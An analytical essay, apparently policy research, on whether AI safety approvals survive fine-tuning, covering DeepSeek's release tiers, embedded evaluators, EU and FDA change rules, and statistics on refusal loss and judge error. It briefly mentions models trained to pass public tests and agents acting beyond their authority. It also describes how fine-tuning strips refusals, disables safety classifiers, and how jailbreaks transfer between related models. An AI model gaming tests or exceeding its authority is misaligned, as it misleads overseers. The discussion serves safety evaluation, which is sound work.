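Under a relative standard, a model's tier can change while its weights stay the same. Suppose DeepSeek holds back an L2 model in December because of its hacking ability, and another company publishes one that is better at hacking in March. DeepSeek's model is now L1 and no longer needs to go to the committee. This makes some sense, because withholding a weaker model achieves less once a stronger one is public. But if several companies followed the same rule, each L2 release would raise the threshold for all of them. DeepSeek does at least plan to record a model's cumulative contribution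 to a risk as well as its marginal one, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the document.

According to that account, DeepSeek is also to prioritise safeguards for L2 models that still work after release. On the evidence so far, this favours filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data over training the model to refuse.

Removing the filters is a weaker test than retraining the weights, however, because it only shows how the published model behaves when nobody modifies it. None of the open-weight models in TamperBench withstood retraining, so a model could pass DeepSeek's test without filters and fail badly a week after publication, once someone has retrained it. Neither ChinaTechNews nor 程 describes a requirement to test models after hostile fine-tuning, which would be the obvious addition.

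The policy doesn't cover derivatives that other people make. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the tiers as applying to DeepSeek's own unreleased models. After releasing a model, the company will follow public reports and research on it and accept feedback, but it can't recall the weights. The company also says that its licence and terms of use address the harms it has identified, which is difficult to reconcile with its release of most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence.

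Each model card will give the model's version, the risk areas assessed, a summary of the results and the reasons for release. If someone fine-tunes the model and copies the card, the card would still describe the original model, not the fine-tuned one.

### Why an ethics committee is not an outside reviewer

DeepSeek's own committee approves L2 and L3 releases. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), it has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, who come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee invites outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate safety separate from those who manage releases, but some of the people voting on a release may have built the model, and all of them work for a company that benefits from the release.

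An internal committee can see everything and act before a release. It can also block one, which outside evaluators generally can't. But outsiders have to take its judgement on trust. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews reports that the company has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. A committee could therefore approve an L3 model on weak grounds without anyone else being able to tell.

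Concordia AI's review was more independent, but not completely, because DeepSeek commissioned it and some of the red lines in DeepSeek's policy come from a framework that Concordia AI co-wrote. Concordia AI identified the version it examined in its report as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic went further in October 2026 by letting evaluators work inside the company. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access like an employee's. The team has six members, who get company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic has no veto over them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), though it may require redactions.

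METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

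All this concerns Anthropic's own models and practices. If another company distils Claude's answers into a student model, METR's access to Anthropic doesn't let it examine the student, and a favourable report on Claude doesn't show whether the student kept any of Claude's caution.

OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. These assessors also examine OpenAI, not the people who build on its work. This gap matters more for OpenAI because it has published open-weight models, gpt-oss, which anyone can retrain. An assessor could test the original before release, including by attacking it with fine-tuning, but would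 have no special access to other people's derivatives.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), implements a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline. Several of the six publish open-weight models that have a very large number of derivatives, but the accord commits only the companies that signed it, so an audit of Meta wouldn't cover someone who fine-tunes Llama at home.

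Such reviewers may also not be independent enough. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it brought in as an evaluator, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that the science is unsettled too. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access. This is particularly relevant to derivatives, because another developer can rerun a published test on a modified model but can't reproduce the impressions six people formed over months inside a company.

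### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a more definite rule about changes, although it applies to complete systems, not models. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must carry out a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

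A change made after a system goes on the market counts as substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects whether the system still meets the requirements, or if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For example, if a company fine-tunes its recruitment software on new CVs and the software becomes much less accurate for older applicants, the change is probably substantial, however little the weights changed. Translating the software's menus would not be a substantial change.

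The Act also covers changes by other people. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider largely steps out of that role. This rule suits derivatives much better than the one-third compute threshold for general-purpose models, because it depends on what the change does rather than how much computation it takes. However, whoever makes the change is responsible for noticing its effects, and may not have tested for them.

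For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the rule requires a new assessment but often no outside approval.

The Act originally set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under that later timetable, the duty to reassess a changed system does not yet apply to anyone. Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply remain exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives their owners a reason not to change them, even when an update would make them safer.

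### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves with retraining, so in 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lets the manufacturer get approval for some changes before making them.

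Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer should use such a plan to describe the intended changes, explain how it will make and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The account of methods should cover the data, the retraining procedure, the performance measures and how updates reach users. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. If it doesn't, or if the manufacturer wants to alter the plan, the FDA generally has to review the change.

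Suppose a hypothetical device flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new makes of scanner if the new version catches at least 92% of strokes in a sealed test set and does no more than two points worse than the approved version for any age group. The manufacturer couldn't release a version under the plan if it caught 94% overall but did five points worse among patients over 80. Adapting the device to diagnose tumours would fall outside the plan however well it performed, because authorised changes must stay within the device's intended use.

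A plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to its own device, so another company that obtained the weights and fine-tuned them couldn't rely on it. If a manufacturer builds on another developer's language model, that developer may update or retire the version in the device at a time the plan didn't anticipate.

The EU Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning while in use. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

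### Three triggers for renewal

Requiring a new approval after every change is the easiest rule to enforce, since it only takes comparing two hashes. Some evidence also supports it. The study of 100 fine-tuned models showed that nobody can tell from the size or purpose of a change that it is safe.

Most people who make derivatives could not afford the reviews. If each review cost $20,000 (an invented figure), approving the 146 known derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 would cost $2.9 million, and hobbyists and small companies would pay much of it. The rule would also delay repairs. Restoring some of a model's lost refusals can take only seconds, but the unsafe version might remain in use for weeks until the safer one was approved. Developers would make fewer updates or stop seeking approval.

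A threshold exempts small changes from full review. If it is based on safety scores rather than computation, somebody has to test every derivative to find out which ones need a full review, but that is still much less work than fully reviewing them all.

The threshold is hard to set because test scores are noisy. Suppose the approved model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the test contains 400 of them. Each measured refusal rate then has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of 2.1 points. If a measured fall of more than two points triggers a review, about one in six unchanged models will trigger it. A threshold of five points cuts false alarms to about one in a hundred. But if each version is compared only with the previous one, a developer could make four updates that each lower the rate by four points,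 for a total fall of 16 points, without triggering a review. The comparison should therefore always be with the version that the reviewer approved.

A plan approved in advance avoids most of this by settling the tests and limits before anyone has an interest in a particular result. It works best for a device with one purpose and a clear measure of success. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a plan to test them all, so an updated model could pass every planned test and still no longer refuse requests about nerve agents. Writing a plan also takes regulatory expertise that a hospital supplier probably has but a three-person company probably doesn't. And a developer who publishes open weights can't list in advance what thousands of people will do with them.

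For products with a known purpose and an identifiable manufacturer, an approved plan seems the best of the three, with a full review for anything outside it. For open-weight derivatives, a score threshold is more realistic, particularly if the original developer publishes the tests. A platform such as Hugging Face could then run them on popular derivatives and spread the cost. Someone could train a model to pass a public test, so the platform would have to keep some questions secret. Auditing a training recipe and approving it for repeated use might suit a company that makes many similar derivatives.

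All three triggers respond to changes in the model, but an approval can go out of date even if the model stays the same. A reviewer may approve a model in March because nobody can get past its safeguards, and in June someone may publish a way to do it. The hash still matches, the scores on the old tests haven't changed, and the manufacturer has followed its plan. Only a regularly scheduled review, or one triggered by new attacks, would catch this.

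## Load-bearing properties and how to measure whether they persist

Anyone renewing a model's approval has to know which properties the approval relied on and whether the model still has them. Later training repairs some properties when they are damaged. If a training step damages a medical model's knowledge of drug doses, the model makes more mistakes on the medical examples, the loss rises, and later steps repair the damage. That knowledge is mechanically load-bearing because the loss depends on it. The same model's refusals are usually load-bearing only in the evidential sense, meaning that the approval relied on them but the loss doesn't depend on them, so later training doesn't repair them.

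A model can lose its refusals without losing much else. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a way to find the tiny fraction of a model's parameters that produces its refusals. Deleting those parameters destroyed the refusals but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, only from 53.9% to 52.5%. This may not be true of every safety property. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that finding a separate mechanism for refusals in some models doesn't show that safety as a whole is separate from a model's other abilities. An assistant's habit of admitting uncertainty, for instance, may be harder to separate from its competence.

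### A safety argument, premise by premise

Suppose a company that sells laboratory supplies fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer questions on its website. It wants to argue that the assistant won't give anyone meaningful help with making a biological weapon. The argument might have four premises:

1. The assistant doesn't know how to make such a weapon, because the parent's developer filtered that material out of the training text.
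2. The assistant refuses to help with weapons.
3. A filter on the company's server blocks any dangerous answer that the assistant gives anyway.
4. The test results behind these claims apply to the version on the website.

The table shows which premise fails when the assistant loses each property.

| Property lost | Premise that fails | Likely cause | What the company would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
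| Ignorance of weapons | 1 | Fine-tuning on biology papers, or a search tool that finds them | Better answers about biology |
| Refusals | 2 | Ordinary fine-tuning on customers' questions | Perhaps fewer complaints about unhelpful answers |
| Outside filter | 3 | Someone runs the weights elsewhere, or retraining spoils the filter | Probably nothing |

The fourth premise fails in any of these cases if the company tested only the parent.

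The filter protects the website but not copies of the model that run elsewhere. A filter is often a model too, with the same weakness as the one it guards. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested three purpose-built safety classifiers and found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a classifier lose its safety function entirely. A company that fine-tunes its filter on its customers' messages therefore has to retest the filter too.

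An example with invented numbers shows how much each premise contributes. Suppose the assistant knows the answer to 10% of dangerous requests, fails to refuse 5% of them, and has a filter that misses 10% of dangerous answers. If these failures are independent, one dangerous request in 2,000 succeeds. If fine-tuning raises the share it fails to refuse to 50%, one in 200 succeeds. If someone then runs the weights without the filter, one in 20 does. The failures are probably not independent, though, because a request in an unusual language might get past both the refusals and the filter. One in 2,000 is therefore likely too optimistic.

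### Losses that look like improvements

The refusal premise is the riskiest of these for a company that keeps the model on its own server. Ordinary training is enough to make it false, and honest customers have no reason to complain when that happens.

*Lost in Refusal* shows how this can happen. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, to summarise news articles in one sentence. Its summaries then matched the reference summaries much better, gaining 8.2 points on a standard measure of overlap. But an automated judge also flagged 4.5 percentage points more of its Korean answers to harmful requests. Testing only the summaries would have shown an improvement, while a broader test would also have detected a decline, because the model got somewhat worse at following general instructions.

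Hawkins and colleagues likewise found that changes in safety across languages did not track general measures of ability. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between how secure AI agents are and how useful they are, but this is compatible with that finding because it compares different developers' models. A better developer may well produce a model that is both safer and more useful, and fine-tuning that model can still improve one property while damaging the other.

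### Comparing a derivative with its parent

The parent and the derivative have to be given the same tests under the same conditions. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that rates from different judges are not interchangeable. It also compares Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, since switching it can change measured safety without changing any weights. The tests should include harmless requests that sound alarming. Seth and colleagues score those separately, so that a model can't raise its safety score by refusing them.

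The average change across derivative models is not a good substitute for comparing a model with the one it was derived from. Of the 14 medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, only seven gave fewer unsafe responses than their general-purpose counterparts, although the average rate was 3.4 percentage points lower. A hospital that knew only the average could not tell whether its own model had started giving more unsafe responses or fewer.

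The choice of test can also reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning on school maths, gave fewer harmful answers than its parent on one benchmark and more on another. In most of the paper's experiments, measured safety got worse during the first one or two passes over the data and then improved. Fraser and colleagues, however, found that it stayed worse or deteriorated further with more training. A developer therefore has to test the version it will release rather than an earlier snapshot.

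Some tests should use inputs that differ greatly from the fine-tuning data. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya on harmless instructions in English and Chinese, the judge flagged about 18% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, even though the training data contained no Korean. In the main version of the experiment, which did include Korean, they detected no increase in English. Flagged answers also rose by 11.7 percentage points in Thai, another language absent from the training data. Testing only in English would have missed these increases.

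Tests within the field a model is fine-tuned for also matter, as the credit-risk assistant showed. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned for medicine did worse than its parent on all six safety measures, which included handling contradictory information and treating demographic groups alike.

Results should include the worst topic, language and attack as well as the average. For a model that hostile users can retrain, the worst case should come from a search over attacks, as in TamperBench. Tests of a derivative should also include attacks that work on its parent, because the two normally share a pretraining run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave copies of small models the same safety training with the examples in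 a different order. Copies from the same pretraining run failed on almost exactly the same jailbreaks, while the failures of models from separate pretraining runs on the same data overlapped noticeably less. A developer who pretrains a replacement from scratch should therefore search for new attacks.

Developers should also repeat the training with a different random seed, which sets things such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same harmless data with the same settings, and its harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Chance can even reverse a comparison between defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for the RepNoise defence in three runs, and scores between 24.6 and 27.5 for another defence, BECON. RepNoise was less harmful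 than BECON in the first run but more harmful on average.

Error bars based on the number of test questions leave out the variance between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variance was roughly twice the variance from sampling test questions. It treats repeating a run as a way to find out how precise the measurement is.

Finally, the tests need to cover what the model does, since a model can still endorse rules it no longer follows. *AgentCanary* scores an agent's actions separately from its awareness of an attack, because an agent can avoid doing harm without recognising the attack. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that scores for refusing or complying also don't measure whether an agent stayed within its authority. If the laboratory supplier's assistant can place orders, a test should check whether it ever places one the customer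 didn't authorise, since a set of harmful questions won't reveal this.

### Failure rates belong to the recipe

Many companies retrain a model regularly, and fine-tuning services train a new one for each customer. Each training run can fail even if earlier ones succeeded, so a good score for an earlier model is only partly relevant to a new one.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, call that process a recipe, which includes the parent model, the data, the training procedure, the settings and the software, but not the random seed. They propose that developers publish a "recipe card" stating how many times they ran the recipe and how many of the resulting models scored below a set minimum. In October 2026, they looked at the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. None of it included how often training failed, and only three models had results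 from more than one run.

A training recipe's average score doesn't show how often it fails. Choi and colleagues ran 36 recipes 59 times each to train models that detect false answers, with a minimum acceptable score of 0.70. One recipe averaged 0.884, but 12 of its 59 models fell below the minimum, several no better than chance. Of the 27 recipes whose average met the minimum, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

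Even a perfect record allows for some failures. If a recipe fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 clean runs, it gives an upper bound of 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. A recipe that fails one time in ten would still produce 30 clean runs about 4% of the time. A single failure among the 30 would raise the bound to about 15%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

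Choi and colleagues calculate that a developer needs at least 22, 59 or 459 runs without a failure to support a maximum failure rate of 10%, 5% or 1%. These numbers assume that the developer accepts a chance of wrongly approving a recipe that fails too often equal to the maximum failure rate in each case. The developer has to set the minimum score and the number of runs in advance and count every run.

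Their experiment measured accuracy, but the same calculation works for refusals if a run counts as a failure when, for example, the model refuses fewer than 90% of harmful requests on any topic. The repeated runs are manageable for small models. Thirty fine-tunes like Nikkumbh and colleagues' would take about 39 hours on a laptop, not counting the tests.

A bound applies only to the recipe it was measured on, including its training data. One of Choi and colleagues' procedures had no failures in 59 runs on question answering but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue. The laboratory supplier therefore couldn't rely on a fine-tuning service's record of no failures with other customers' data.

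### When the judge is wrong

Most of these measurements rely on another model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found the judges unreliable on answers produced under attack, partly because models write in different styles and attacks distort their answers. Fine-tuning also changes a model's style, so a judge's verdict may reflect the new style as well as any new harm.

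In November 2026, *Lost in Refusal* measured how large this error can be. After Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, the judge flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the three runs without knowing which model had written them. All three found an increase, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. A member of the team had also read samples and found no statistically significant increase. For a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, two of four readers found an increase.

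The judge also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of Tiny Aya's answers to harmless Korean requests. If style alone caused those extra flags, the real increase on harmful requests was about 7.2 points instead of 12.7. The correction is rough, because the harmless requests were written to sound unsafe and nobody checked the answers to them.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested whether any disturbance of the weights would have had the same effect. They made two sets of random weight changes, each as large as the fine-tuning change in every part of the network. The rate of flagged Korean answers changed by +0.3 and −0.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change, while fine-tuning in the same run had raised it by 14.1. The direction of the weight change must therefore matter, not only its size. However, this control doesn't rule out errors by the judge, since random changes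 may not alter a model's style the way fine-tuning does.

Judges can also misclassify a broken model as dangerous. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, the model answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used judge, classed many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. The most accurate version of the model had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% for its parent, and at least some of that increase was probably spurious. Conversely, a judge that treats every meaningless answer as safe would give a high safety score to a model that can no longer answer anything.

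Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here GPT-2, and a high value suggests the answers are incoherent. They also suggest putting the safety questions into the format the model was trained on. A model trained on multiple-choice questions might reply "B" to an open question about explosives, which gives no harmful information, but still choose the harmful option in a multiple-choice question.

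### Deciding how much may rest on a property

A developer can use the following procedure to decide how far a safety argument should depend on a property.

1. Write out the argument and remove the property. If the conclusion still holds, the property is a useful extra and needs only routine tests.
2. List the changes that someone is likely to make to the model, including retraining, compression and new tools. If the weights are public, include deliberate attacks.
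3. Collect evidence for each of those changes, and use the unfavourable end of the range instead of the average. Check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.
4. Estimate the harm if the property is missing, and whether anyone could notice and reverse the mistake in time.
5. If the remaining risk is too high, add a safeguard that doesn't fail for the same reason, restrict the use, or don't release the model.

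The amount of evidence available depends largely on who can change the model.

| Who can change the model | Evidence needed | How much may rest on its refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the company runs one fixed version | Tests of that version | As much as the tests support |
| The company, by regular retraining | Repeated runs of the recipe and a test of each new version | The whole argument only if mistakes are minor and reversible |
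| An outside supplier that doesn't publish its recipe | Tests of each version the supplier delivers | Less, because nobody can measure the recipe's failure rate |
| Anyone, because the weights are public | Worst-case results after hostile retraining | Nothing, on present evidence, if an attacker could do serious harm |

The third situation is common. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that reuse other people's fine-tuned models and must decide whether to deploy, block or repair them without full information about how the supplier made them.

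Frequent retraining calls for particular caution. Let $q$ be the upper bound on the chance that a new version has lost the property, $m$ the chance that the company's tests miss the loss, and $k$ the number of versions it trains in a year. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one bad version reaches customers is at most

$$1-(1-qm)^k.$$

Suppose the laboratory supplier has 30 clean runs of its recipe, so $q$ is about 0.1, and retrains the assistant every month. If it doesn't test the new versions, $m$ is 1 and the chance of releasing at least one bad version in a year could be as high as 72%. If its tests catch nine bad versions in ten, the limit falls to about 11%.

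An 11% risk might be acceptable if the worst result were a few rude answers, which the company could correct the next day. It would be far too high if only refusals prevented the assistant from helping someone make a weapon. The supplier should therefore choose a parent that never learned the dangerous material, keep the filter running, and retest both whenever it changes the model, the filter or the assistant's access to search.
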